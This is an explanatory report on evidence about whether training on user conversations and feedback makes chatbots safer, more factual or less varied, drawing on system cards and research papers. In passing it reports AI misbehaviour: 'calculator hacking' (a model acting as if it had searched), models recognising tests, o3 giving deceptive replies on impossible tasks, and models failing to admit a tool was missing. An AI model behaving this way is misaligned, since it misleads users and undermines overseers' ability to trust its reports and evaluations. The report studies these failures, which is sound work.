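Later scores on the hard sets don't show steady progress. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports a 4.1% failure rate for self-harm, up from 1.3% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI considered the two models on par overall and most of the declines statistically insignificant. OpenAI's figures for the faster Instant models put the share of safe replies about self-harm at 83.6% for GPT-5.1, 93.6% for GPT-5.2, 88.4% for GPT-5.3 and 87.8% for GPT-5.5. In *GPT 5.5*, a review of the April card, Zvi Mowshowitz also saw no improvement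 on mental health. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI reported results on par with or better than those of GPT-5.6 Sol and repeated its warning that these error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Replaying real conversations before a release

A company can also test a new model on ordinary conversations before release. Williams and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The team used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and could then compare the forecast with the real rate.

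The study covered about 1.3 million de-identified conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts may be less accurate for people who opt out.

Replayed conversations also look real to the model. This matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with users. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of replayed ones.

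Replaying predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases where the real rate of a type of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. OpenAI's hard sets predicted it in 7. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where every model had passed all the prompts, so the scores could not reflect any change.

Predicting how often something will happen proved harder. For GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. Replies encouraging emotional reliance were forecast to fall slightly, from 12.6 to 10.6 per 100,000, but they rose to 32.1. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their test system and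 the live product, which engineers may be able to fix.

Testing a model by replaying past user conversations can miss the rarest harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.

Sessions with agents that use tools are hard to replay because the agents' actions can change files or send messages. The team had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation and a copy of the code. Given a real session and an imitated one, a model did no better than chance at picking the real one. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to assess GPT-6 Astra, which received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. These internal tasks may not reflect what customers ask agents to do.

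### Failures nobody thought to look for

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and no test existed for it. Williams and colleagues later ran an automated search of replayed conversations for unfamiliar misbehaviour, and concluded that the search would have found the problem before release. This result is encouraging, but it covers a single fault that was fairly common and that the team already knew about.

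*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used people's reactions to search for such faults. AI judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, then tried to work out whether ChatGPT had caused it. Such conversations were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

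In one case, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete single cells or whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that deleted whole rows, and the user lost everything. A reviewer might have approved the reply before the user described the result. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, which was harmless at first but had become maddening by the eighth message.

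OpenAI uses users' mood here only to decide which conversations to examine and does not train the model to improve it, which avoids the incentive to flatter. But the method is likely to miss harmful responses that please users. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT had polished a message asking someone for a gift card, probably as part of a romance scam. The judges noticed only by luck, because they mistook the pleas in the message for the user's own distress.

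### Training classifiers to detect abuse

In August 2025, Anthropic began asking consumers for permission to train on their chats. Its announcement, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, said this would make the company's systems for detecting harmful content "more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations", but included no measurements.

The claim that user conversations help make models safer is plausible, especially for harmless conversations. Suppose that 100 messages in a million are dangerous, and that a classifier catches 90 of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. It then raises about 1,000 false alarms, and only about one flag in 12 is correct. If better training cuts the false alarm rate to 0.01%, nearly half of the flags are correct. To reduce false alarms that much, the classifier has to learn from harmless messages that look dangerous, such as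 a crime writer's question about poison, and ordinary conversations contain many of these.

BlenderBot 3x provides some direct evidence that user conversations can help make models safer. Meta ran a safety classifier alongside the chatbot and replaced any reply the classifier flagged as unsafe with a stock one. The original classifier was trained on public datasets, mostly written by crowdworkers. It had an F1 score of 51 on real BlenderBot conversations. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of unsafe messages caught, and 100 is perfect.) The score rose to 98 after Xu and colleagues added labelled conversations from the public website to the training data.

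The comparison is somewhat unfair to the old classifier. It had been filtering the live chatbot, so the unsafe replies left in the data were the ones it had missed. The new classifier also did worse on one of four older tests, a set of deliberately tricky messages, where the score fell from 86 to 79. Testing Anthropic's claim would require comparing how many dangerous and harmless conversations its classifiers flag in a fresh sample, with and without training on user chats.

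### Could experts and invented conversations do the job?

Experts are unlikely to think of everything users do. No one at OpenAI had written a test for a browser used as a calculator, and Meta's crowdworkers had not prepared its classifier for conversations with the public. Real conversations also show how often a failure occurs, which invented ones can't do by themselves.

But a company may not need its own users' recent chats to forecast how often a model will misbehave. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) replayed WildChat conversations, which volunteers had donated two to three years earlier. Its forecasts were off by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. They were much worse for failures linked to tool use, which is rare in WildChat. Williams and colleagues found average errors of 2.4-fold with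 WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent ChatGPT conversations. Recent data therefore improves the forecasts, but old donated data is a usable substitute when forecasting failures in ordinary chat.

Synthetic conversations alone can be enough to rank models. Anthropic's Petri, a tool that generates long conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour, ranked 11 models almost exactly as Sheahan and Carroll did with WildChat, and the two rankings matched on 53 of 55 pairs of models. This may mean that ordinary chats reveal how a model would behave when the stakes are high. Sheahan and Carroll also consider the possibility that Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults, such as invented facts, rather than serious misbehaviour.

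OpenAI tests its models partly on invented conversations about sensitive topics. According to its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it introduced tests in which a simulated user talks at length about mental health, emotional reliance or self-harm. In May 2026 it described an update, developed with mental health experts, that helps ChatGPT notice danger building up over a conversation. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), safe replies improved by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm and by 16% in those about harming others. The test conversations imitated high-risk situations, so the improvement in real ones may differ. OpenAI does not specify where the training conversations came from.

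For the most severe harms, the rarity of real cases is a reason to rely on experts. A company shouldn't wait for a real user to get help with a biological weapon before training its model to refuse, and a sample of ordinary chats would probably not contain such a case anyway. Real conversations are most useful for common and moderately rare failures, and for discovering failures the company didn't know about. Once it knows about a failure, experts can write variations on it and the correct replies. The benefit of also training on the original chats is much less clear.

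No company has published the comparison that would settle whether user conversations help make models safer. It would involve training the same model twice, once on real user conversations and once on conversations produced by experts and simulations, with the same number of examples and the same guidelines for good replies. Clinicians or other independent judges would then assess both versions on new real conversations and on rare, severe cases.

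The closest test of whether user conversations make models safer is an experiment by Xu and colleagues with the small BlenderBot. Adding public dialogue collections left the share of good replies at about 83%, while adding real conversations labelled by a reward model raised it to 90%. But the public collections were mostly unrelated to safety, and the same reward model scored the results. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022) proposed that developers keep a running record of what a system optimises for, what they assume about it and what evidence would challenge those assumptions. A company that says it needs user data for safety could publish a comparison like Xu's in such a record.

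A third version trained only on volunteered conversations, such as those in WildChat, would be useful. If it did as well as the version trained on ordinary users' chats, safety would be a weak reason to use everyone's conversations by default.

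## Do user conversations and feedback make models more factual?

People often ask a chatbot something because they don't know the answer, so their ratings are a poor guide to whether the reply is true. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a language model a hallucination. Because hallucinations are plausible, users often don't give them a thumbs-down.

Suppose a chatbot's best guess on some kind of question is right 30% of the time. In this invented case, users notice 20% of the errors and dislike those replies. They like all the others, including every error they miss. A like counts as +1, a dislike as −1 and "I don't know" as 0. Out of 100 guesses:

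- 30 are right, and users like them.
- 56 are wrong, but users don't notice and like them anyway.
- 14 are wrong, and users notice and dislike them.

Users therefore give guessing an average score of 0.86 − 0.14 = +0.72. Someone who knew all the answers would give it 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40. Training on the users' ratings teaches the model to guess, when accurate ratings would have taught it to admit that it doesn't know.

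Suppose users rate an answer −1 if they notice an error and +1 otherwise, and rate "I don't know" 0. If p is the chance that a guess is right and d is the share of errors that users notice, the average rating for guessing is 1 − 2d(1 − p). When users notice fewer than half of the errors, this is above zero even if every guess is wrong, so the model does best by always answering. With p at 30%, users would have to notice more than 71% of errors before "I don't know" scored better. Real ratings are messier, since most people leave none and some dislike correct answers. But many users would also dislike "I don't know", which favors guessing even more.

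### Tests that reward guessing

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) finds a similar incentive in the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give points only for right answers. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, while one that admits it doesn't know gets nothing, so over thousands of questions the model that guesses scores higher.

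OpenAI illustrates this with two of its small models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, which they answered without web access:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini (older) |
|---|---|---|
| No specific answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it gives almost three times as many wrong answers. When the newer model does answer, it is right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each wrong answer would put the newer model ahead.

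OpenAI proposes penalising confident errors more than uncertainty and giving partial credit for expressing doubt appropriately. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −k and "I don't know" scores 0, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). This threshold is 50% for k = 1 and 75% for k = 3. k might be low for a pub quiz and very high for a question about drug doses. OpenAI adds that a few new tests of this kind would achieve little while the main tests still reward guessing.

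The two models differ in other ways too, so the table can't show that scoring caused the difference. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on the table, and it applies even more strongly to users' ratings. Users reward wrong answers when they miss the error, while an accuracy test gives those answers no points.

Scoring explains why post-training fails to remove hallucinations, but they originate in pre-training, when a model learns from fluent text without labels for what is true. It can learn spelling, which follows patterns, but it can't work out a little-known person's birthday from patterns. When OpenAI researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the dissertation by one of them, Adam Kalai, it confidently gave three different wrong titles.

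### What users know that developers don't

Users can contribute realistic questions, error reports, and corrections, but the questions don't come with answers. InstructGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 after learning from answers and rankings provided by contractors rather than users.

A user's error report is useful even when the user is mistaken, provided somebody checks it, because checking claims that someone has doubted is more efficient than checking claims at random. However, users report only the errors they notice. A reader may never find out that a quotation is fake, whereas a programmer soon notices when a command doesn't exist.

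A correction, such as the pharmacist's warning in the ibuprofen chat, adds a proposed answer, which also needs checking. Training on even a true correction can do harm if the fact is new to the model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They sorted short factual questions by how reliably one of Google's PaLM 2 models could already answer them, then fine-tuned the model on sets containing different shares of questions it couldn't answer. The model learned the answers to those questions much more slowly than the rest. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers to other questions, including some it could answer before. Its accuracy fell in proportion to the number of new facts it had learned.

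One explanation is that such training teaches the model to state things its existing knowledge doesn't support. Stopping training early prevented most of the damage, because by then the model had mostly learned the examples that fitted what it already knew. The experiment used short questions without web search, so the size of the effect in a modern chatbot is uncertain.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues found a related problem with single facts in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* (2025). They trained models on 1,320 short texts, many of them outlandish. A model that had learned a surprising word from one text sometimes used it in unrelated contexts. The lower the word's probability before training, the stronger this effect was. This held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. The team reduced the effect by 50–95%, either by rewriting the text to make the word less surprising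 or by discarding the largest changes to the weights.

Users' corrections contain many facts that a model is unlikely to have learned, such as a new bus timetable or last week's change to a tax form. These findings suggest that a company should be wary of fine-tuning a model to repeat such facts. It could instead use the users' questions to train the model to search for answers, or keep them to test the model.

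### Training on checked claims

Since users can't supply the verdict, factuality training gets it from sources. The usual method works like this:

1. The model writes several replies to a question, which may come from a real user.
2. A second model splits each reply into separate factual claims.
3. That model, or another, looks up each claim and marks it as true, false or unsure.
4. Software combines the verdicts into a score for the reply.
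5. The score serves as the reward signal in reinforcement learning. Alternatively, the best and worst replies form a preference pair for a method such as DPO.

In the ibuprofen chat, the claims might be that lisinopril lowers blood pressure, that ibuprofen relieves pain and that the two are fine together. The first two are true, but the third is false, and it is the answer to the woman's question. A simple percentage of true claims would make the reply look much better than it is, so the score has to reflect how serious each error is.

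A model can also raise such a score by making fewer, safer claims. A reply with nine true claims and one false one scores 90%, but a reply with a single true claim scores 100%. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on this kind of score wrote less detailed and less relevant replies. The paper's reward therefore combined the share of supported claims with measures of detail and relevance. On six tests, the hallucination rate fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points, while detail increased by 23%.

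Rewarding detail can go wrong in the opposite direction, since longer answers give a model more chances to score points. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports this problem in the company's health tests. On the version for clinicians, OpenAI now deducts 1.47 points out of 100 for every 500 characters beyond the first 2,000.

Training also has to score "I don't know" higher than a wrong answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward with separate values for right answers, hallucinations and abstentions. This is the truth-based scoring from the invented case. Compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, it reduced hallucinations by 28.9% across four knowledge tests.

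OpenAI did something similar for whole tasks when it trained GPT-5's reasoning model. The company says it gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for saying so. Engineers switched off its web browser, made tools return errors, or removed an essential part of a request. When an image was missing, the older model o3 gave deceptive replies 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the new model. With broken browsing tools, the rate fell from 61% to 11%. The engineers knew in advance that the tasks were impossible, so they didn't need users to detect false answers.

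The problem persisted in 2026. In September, OpenAI reported results from a test where a task needed web search but the search tool was unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit that the tool was unavailable ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra did at the highest level of reasoning. The sections on hallucination in OpenAI's cards for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and Astra give test results but don't explain how the company trained the models to be accurate.

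Training a model for another purpose can also affect its accuracy. OpenAI reported that after the October 2025 update that improved ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations, wrong answers on SimpleQA rose from 49% to 52% and right answers fell from 46% to 44%. These changes are small and may be partly due to chance, but a test of mental-health replies would not have shown them.

### Accuracy on realistic ChatGPT questions

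For GPT-5's release in August 2025, OpenAI tested accuracy on prompts representative of production traffic, with web browsing switched on. A grading model with web access extracted the factual claims from each reply and checked them for minor and major errors. The last column below is estimated from the other figures.

| Model | Claims with an error | Replies with a major error | Correct claims per reply | Wrong claims per reply (estimate) |
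|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3, its predecessor | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5, fast | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o, its predecessor | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

The reasoning model's improvement is impressive because, according to OpenAI's figures, its replies lost few correct claims. The fast model's improvement is less impressive. It made about 0.4 fewer wrong claims per reply than GPT-4o but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so part of its lower error rate may come from making fewer claims.

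The choice of o3 as a baseline also makes the reasoning model look better. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, o3 hallucinated 33% of the time, about twice as often as the earlier o1, according to Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors*. GPT-5's improvement over o3 therefore partly reversed an earlier increase in hallucinations.

There is also some doubt about the grader, since human checkers agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to correctly identify errors the humans had missed. That is plausible, because the grader can search the web for every claim. But with disagreement on a quarter of claims, an error rate of 4.5% can't be very precise unless the sample contained unusually many hard cases. The ranking of the models is more reliable than the exact rates if the grader treats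 all the models alike.

Later figures are hard to compare with these. Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 card from December 2025 gives error rates of 1.1% of claims for GPT-5, 1.5% for GPT-5.1 and 0.8% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5's rate was 4.5% in the August test, so the prompts or the grading must have changed. Within the later test, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than GPT-5. The share of replies with a major error also rose, from 7.3% for GPT-5 to 8.8% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 5.8% for GPT-5.2.

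In 2026, OpenAI also reported results for high-stakes subjects. GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on medical, legal and financial prompts, according to OpenAI figures that Peters quoted in The Verge. In August, OpenAI reported that replies with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5 Instant on prompts about the same subjects. The two percentages can't be multiplied together, because the first is for claims and the second is for replies.

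### Tests made from users' complaints

OpenAI now also tests new models on de-identified conversations in which users reported factual errors by earlier models. This is the clearest documented use of user feedback for factuality, but it is for testing rather than training. OpenAI notes that these conversations don't represent ordinary traffic, which is also true of its hard test sets for safety.

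In April 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its replies were only 3% less likely to contain an error. The two results are compatible because GPT-5.5 makes more claims per reply. The 23% figure can't be literally true if more than 81% of GPT-5.4's claims were correct, so it may mean 23% fewer errors per claim.

In a hypothetical case where 10% of a model's claims are wrong and errors are independent, a reply with ten claims has a 65% chance of containing at least one error. Lowering the error rate by 23%, to 7.7%, would reduce that chance to 55%. But if the model also writes longer replies, with 12 or 13 claims each, the chance rises back to about 63%. Each claim is more reliable, but a reader who needs the whole reply to be right gains almost nothing.

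Later models did better, though unevenly. According to the figures Peters quoted, GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on conversations that users had reported. In July, with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI began to report separately how often a model makes any error and how often it repeats the error the user reported. Sol made slightly fewer errors than GPT-5.5 and repeated the reported ones significantly less often. In September, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than Sol and was significantly less likely to repeat reported ones. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings. OpenAI was still using the test on 26 October, in its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra.

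The newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has had a worse reception. It came out on 18 November Beijing time, and the same day the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 reported in *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026) that developers who tried it found more hallucination despite its strong benchmark scores. These first impressions are no substitute for a measured error rate, but they suggest that a model can do well on benchmarks and still disappoint its users.

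Like the hard safety sets, this test favours new models because it consists of older models' failures. Mowshowitz raised this objection to the GPT-5.5 result and expected any new model to have a small advantage. The advantage shrinks if the complaints come from several earlier models. It also shrinks if the older model has to answer the questions again, since it may get some of them right the second time.

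The test also covers only the errors that users notice, which is 20% of them in the invented case. A model could make far fewer obvious mistakes, such as wrong dates for famous events, and still invent quotations as often as before. OpenAI's medical, legal and financial prompts partly fill this gap, because the company selects them by subject rather than from user complaints.

Protecting users' privacy can also interfere with measuring factuality. In a separate test on representative ChatGPT prompts, GPT-5.5 seemed to fabricate facts more often than GPT-5.4. OpenAI suspected that its de-identification was causing false positives, and that these might affect the two models differently. If software has removed a name or date from the conversation, a reply that correctly mentions it can look like a fabrication.

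None of these tests shows that user data made the models more accurate, because OpenAI also changes the size, reasoning and use of web search from one model to the next. OpenAI notes that larger models tend to be more factual. Access to user data is also not enough to make a model more accurate. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5, like its other models, partly on information from users. Yet o3 hallucinated more than its predecessor on PersonQA, and GPT-5 hallucinated less than o3 on realistic ChatGPT questions.

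The separate count of repeated errors is the closest thing to evidence that user data had an effect. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol on users' error reports, we would expect the model to avoid the reported errors more than errors in general, and OpenAI found that it did. But the same pattern could appear without such training, because the reported errors in the test were made by an older model, and a different model is likely to make different mistakes. To distinguish the two explanations, OpenAI would have to compare errors whose reports it used in training with similar errors whose reports it left out.

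## What does training on user preferences do to creativity?

Unlike most factual questions, a request for a story, poem or joke can have many good answers. Researchers who study creativity in language models therefore measure both the quality of each answer and the variety among answers to the same request. Training on preferences can raise quality while reducing variety.

In an invented example, ten people each ask a chatbot for the opening of a story set in a lighthouse and rate the result from 1 to 10. Four get a keeper watching a storm roll in, and each rates it 8. The other six get six different ideas, which they rate 7, 7, 6, 6, 5 and 5. The average is 6.8. After training, nine of the next ten people get the storm and rate it 8, and one gets another idea and rates it 7. The average rises to 7.9, and nobody complains, because each person sees only one opening. But the number of different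 ideas falls from seven to two. A common measure that gives less weight to rare ideas (the exponential of the Shannon entropy) falls from 5.7 to 1.4.

People's writing can also become less varied when they use AI. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), Doshi and Hauser found in 2024 that AI help can raise the ratings of individual stories while making the stories more alike. Padmakumar and He found that essays varied less in content when people wrote them with InstructGPT.

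### How a slight preference becomes a habit

With a penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible policy follows the formula used earlier for sycophancy, written here in full:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(βr(x,y)) / Z(x)

As before, π_ref is the starting model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the training, which is 1 divided by the weight on the penalty. Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Dividing the formula for reply a by the formula for reply b removes Z:

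π*(a|x) / π*(b|x) = [π_ref(a|x) / π_ref(b|x)] × e^(β(r_a − r_b))

If two openings start out equally likely and one scores 0.1 higher, training makes it 2.7 times as likely as the other at β = 10 and 20 times as likely at β = 30. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.001 as an example of a low penalty weight, which makes β 1,000. A gap of 0.01 then makes the higher-scoring opening 22,000 times as likely as the other. If the scores are equal, training doesn't change the ratio, so a good idea that was rare before training stays rare.

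Researchers disagree about whether to call this a collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same formula and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse, because every reply the starting model could give keeps some probability. That is correct, but a writer who asks for ten openings will almost certainly not see one with a probability of one in a million.

Raters' tastes add to the problem. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suspected that people prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. From HelpSteer, a public collection of rated replies, they took 6,874 pairs in which annotators had judged both replies to the same prompt equally correct. Annotators tended to rate a reply as more helpful if a model without post-training found its wording more probable. Zhang and colleagues describe the reward as:

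r = r_true + α log π_ref(y|x)

The first term is the reply's real merit, and α is the strength of the taste for typical text. They estimated α at 0.57 with one model as the yardstick and 0.65 with another. Putting this reward into the formula for the best policy gives:

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β r_true)

Training now raises the starting model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which favours whatever was already common. Suppose the seven lighthouse ideas are equally good, and the starting model picks the storm 40% of the time and each of the others 10%. A power of 2 increases the storm's share to 73%, and a power of 3 to 91%.

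The bias seems real, but its size in practice is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity per token, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole reply, so 0.57 can't be put directly into the formula. The paired replies were also equal only in correctness. Probable text may be clearer or better organised, so some of the apparent preference for familiar text may be due to better writing.

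### How much variety disappears, and when

In an early controlled study, *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight model to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model based on about 64,000 comparisons by contracted annotators. They generated 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After reinforcement learning, the summaries of a given post were much more alike in wording and meaning than after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on contradictions between statements, showed no clear difference.

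Summaries leave little room for invention. In its first tests on general instructions, the team found no meaningful loss of variety, but suspected that its measures worked poorly on long replies. The team also tried a stronger drift penalty. In theory this should preserve variety, but variety fell further. The formula behind that prediction describes the ideal result of training, which real training may not reach.

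*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) tested creative writing, among other tasks, with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish a copy from every stage of training. The model wrote 16 stories per prompt. The effective number of different stories fell from 6.9 before post-training to about 2.6 afterwards, yet an AI judge preferred the post-trained model's stories in more than 97% of comparisons. The vocabulary of the reasoning version's stories became more varied while their content became more alike, so a reader might not notice the repetition at first.

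Preference training caused only part of this loss of variety. Across 15 tasks, supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, removed 62% of the original variety in Olmo's reasoning version, and preference training with DPO then removed another 4%. That version had learned from the writing of just two other models. In the ordinary version, which had learned from more sources, the losses were 38% and 23%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in poems by Tulu 3, another open model, whose variety score fell from 45.4% to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after DPO. Supervised fine-tuning thus reduced variety in these models more than preference training did, although *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* shows that it can also increase variety, depending on the model and the data.

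### Do different chatbots write the same things?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) extracted 26,070 open-ended requests by real users from WildChat, 58% of which asked for creative content. They had more than 70 models answer 100 of the requests 50 times each. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and used these lists to calculate how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8.

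Answers from different models were nearly as close, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases to advertise a phone case, and two Qwen models produced an identical motto for a social media page. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, Jiang and colleagues found two main groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, September 2026) re-examined these results. The original paper compared its similarity scores only with those for answers to unrelated requests, which are about 0.11. Two answers to the same request will be much closer than that even if they have nothing else in common. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore looked at pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief.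 These pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them exceeded 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the repetition is real but weaker than it first appeared.

Answers from 43 of the original models did not support the description of two groups of metaphors. The river appeared in 90.2% of the answers and weaving in only 3.3%. This correction does not make the models look any more inventive.

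Neither study shows how people would have answered. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and people might choose it just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to crowdsource human answers but did not use the responses because they suspected that AI had written most of them. The original study also can't show that preference training caused the similarity, because it did not compare the models with versions from before that training. Jiang and colleagues mention shared training data as another possible cause.

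### Paid raters and real users

None of these studies trained a model on ratings that users gave to their own chats. Kirk and colleagues used contractors' preferences, and some of Olmo's preference data came from an AI judge. *Artificial Hivemind* used real users' requests, but its 31,250 ratings came from annotators recruited for the study. The closest evidence from real users is Meta's experiment with hearts, which made the tone of replies more cheerful but doesn't show whether their ideas also became more alike.

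Training on feedback from real users might reduce variety more than training on feedback from paid raters. A contractor who ranks nine replies to one prompt can notice that eight are alike, whereas a user sees one reply and may find an overused idea original. But a user who asks for a bedtime story every night will soon tire of the same plot and may start to rate surprising stories more highly. No published comparison shows which effect is stronger.

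Users also disagree with one another. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each item and found that people often disagreed about which of two replies was better. Reward models matched the average human score less closely in these cases.

Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, training would make nearly all of a model's outputs match the preference of a narrow majority. If 55% of users prefer stormy openings and 45% prefer quiet ones, the formula for InstructGPT's reward model scores stormy openings higher by log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. If the model starts out writing both equally often, training at β = 10 makes 88% of its openings stormy, and training at β = 30 makes 99.8% stormy.

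### Keeping different tastes apart

A developer could instead decide how often each perspective should appear. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) proposes a method in which an AI judge identifies the perspective behind each reply, and training raises the reward while keeping the mix of perspectives close to a chosen target. In the paper's experiments, this raised the reward on one cultural value and brought the mix of views on another closer to its target. But someone has to choose the perspectives and their shares. In theory, the method also produces the same distribution of replies within each perspective as ordinary training, so a model could write half its openings about storms and half about quiet mornings, yet describe the same quiet morning every time.

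Personalisation adapts the model to each user instead of training it towards one target for everyone. This could increase variety between users while giving each user less varied replies. The tests by Kleine Buening and colleagues can't show whether this happens, because they measured how well replies suited simulated users. The creative-writing scores after training on real follow-up messages can't show it either, because they measure quality, not variety.

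### Rewarding what is good and different

*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DARLING, a method from Meta that multiplies each reply's quality score by a variety score. The model writes eight replies to a prompt, and a classifier identifies which ones mean essentially the same thing. A reply's variety score is the share of the other replies that differ from it.

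Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from two of the other three jokes, so its variety score is 2/3. If its quality score is 0.9, its reward is 0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6. A joke unlike all the others gets a higher reward with a quality score of only 0.7, but not with a quality score of 0.3.

The team trained two Llama models on 10,000 WildChat prompts. They compared DARLING with ordinary reinforcement learning and, for the smaller model, with DivPO, a form of DPO that trains the model toward the most unusual of the good replies.

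| Further training | Distinct answers, 8B model | Creative-writing win rate, 8B model | Distinct answers, 70B model | Creative-writing win rate, 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.28 | 7.1% | 2.95 | 17.7% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2.08 | 61.1% | 2.31 | 89.7% |
| DivPO | 4.34 | 54.4% | – | – |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 68.8% | 4.26 | 91.2% |

Ordinary training made the smaller model's answers less varied, as in the lighthouse example, while DARLING avoided this loss and also improved quality. However, only the prompts came from real users. A reward model scored quality during training, and AI judges decided the win rates. The extra variety could also annoy people. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants the name of one shop that sells leather wallets and doesn't want the reasoning. The original 70B model answered "Amazon" all four times. After DARLING training, it named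 three different shops in four tries, but added a long justification each time.

Other methods adjust the reward according to how rare a reply is. GX-Chen and colleagues raise the reward for good replies that the starting model seldom gives, until all good replies are equally likely. They report more variety with no loss of quality. In the lighthouse example with equally good ideas, this would mean adding log(4)/β to the reward for each rare idea, or about 0.14 at β = 10. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing the reward by the probability of the outcome. Both methods depend on recognising which unusual replies are good, which is harder for stories than for arithmetic problems.

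### Asking for several answers at once

Users can recover some variety without retraining the model. Tuned models can often describe a range of answers that they fail to produce. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that should have chosen evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

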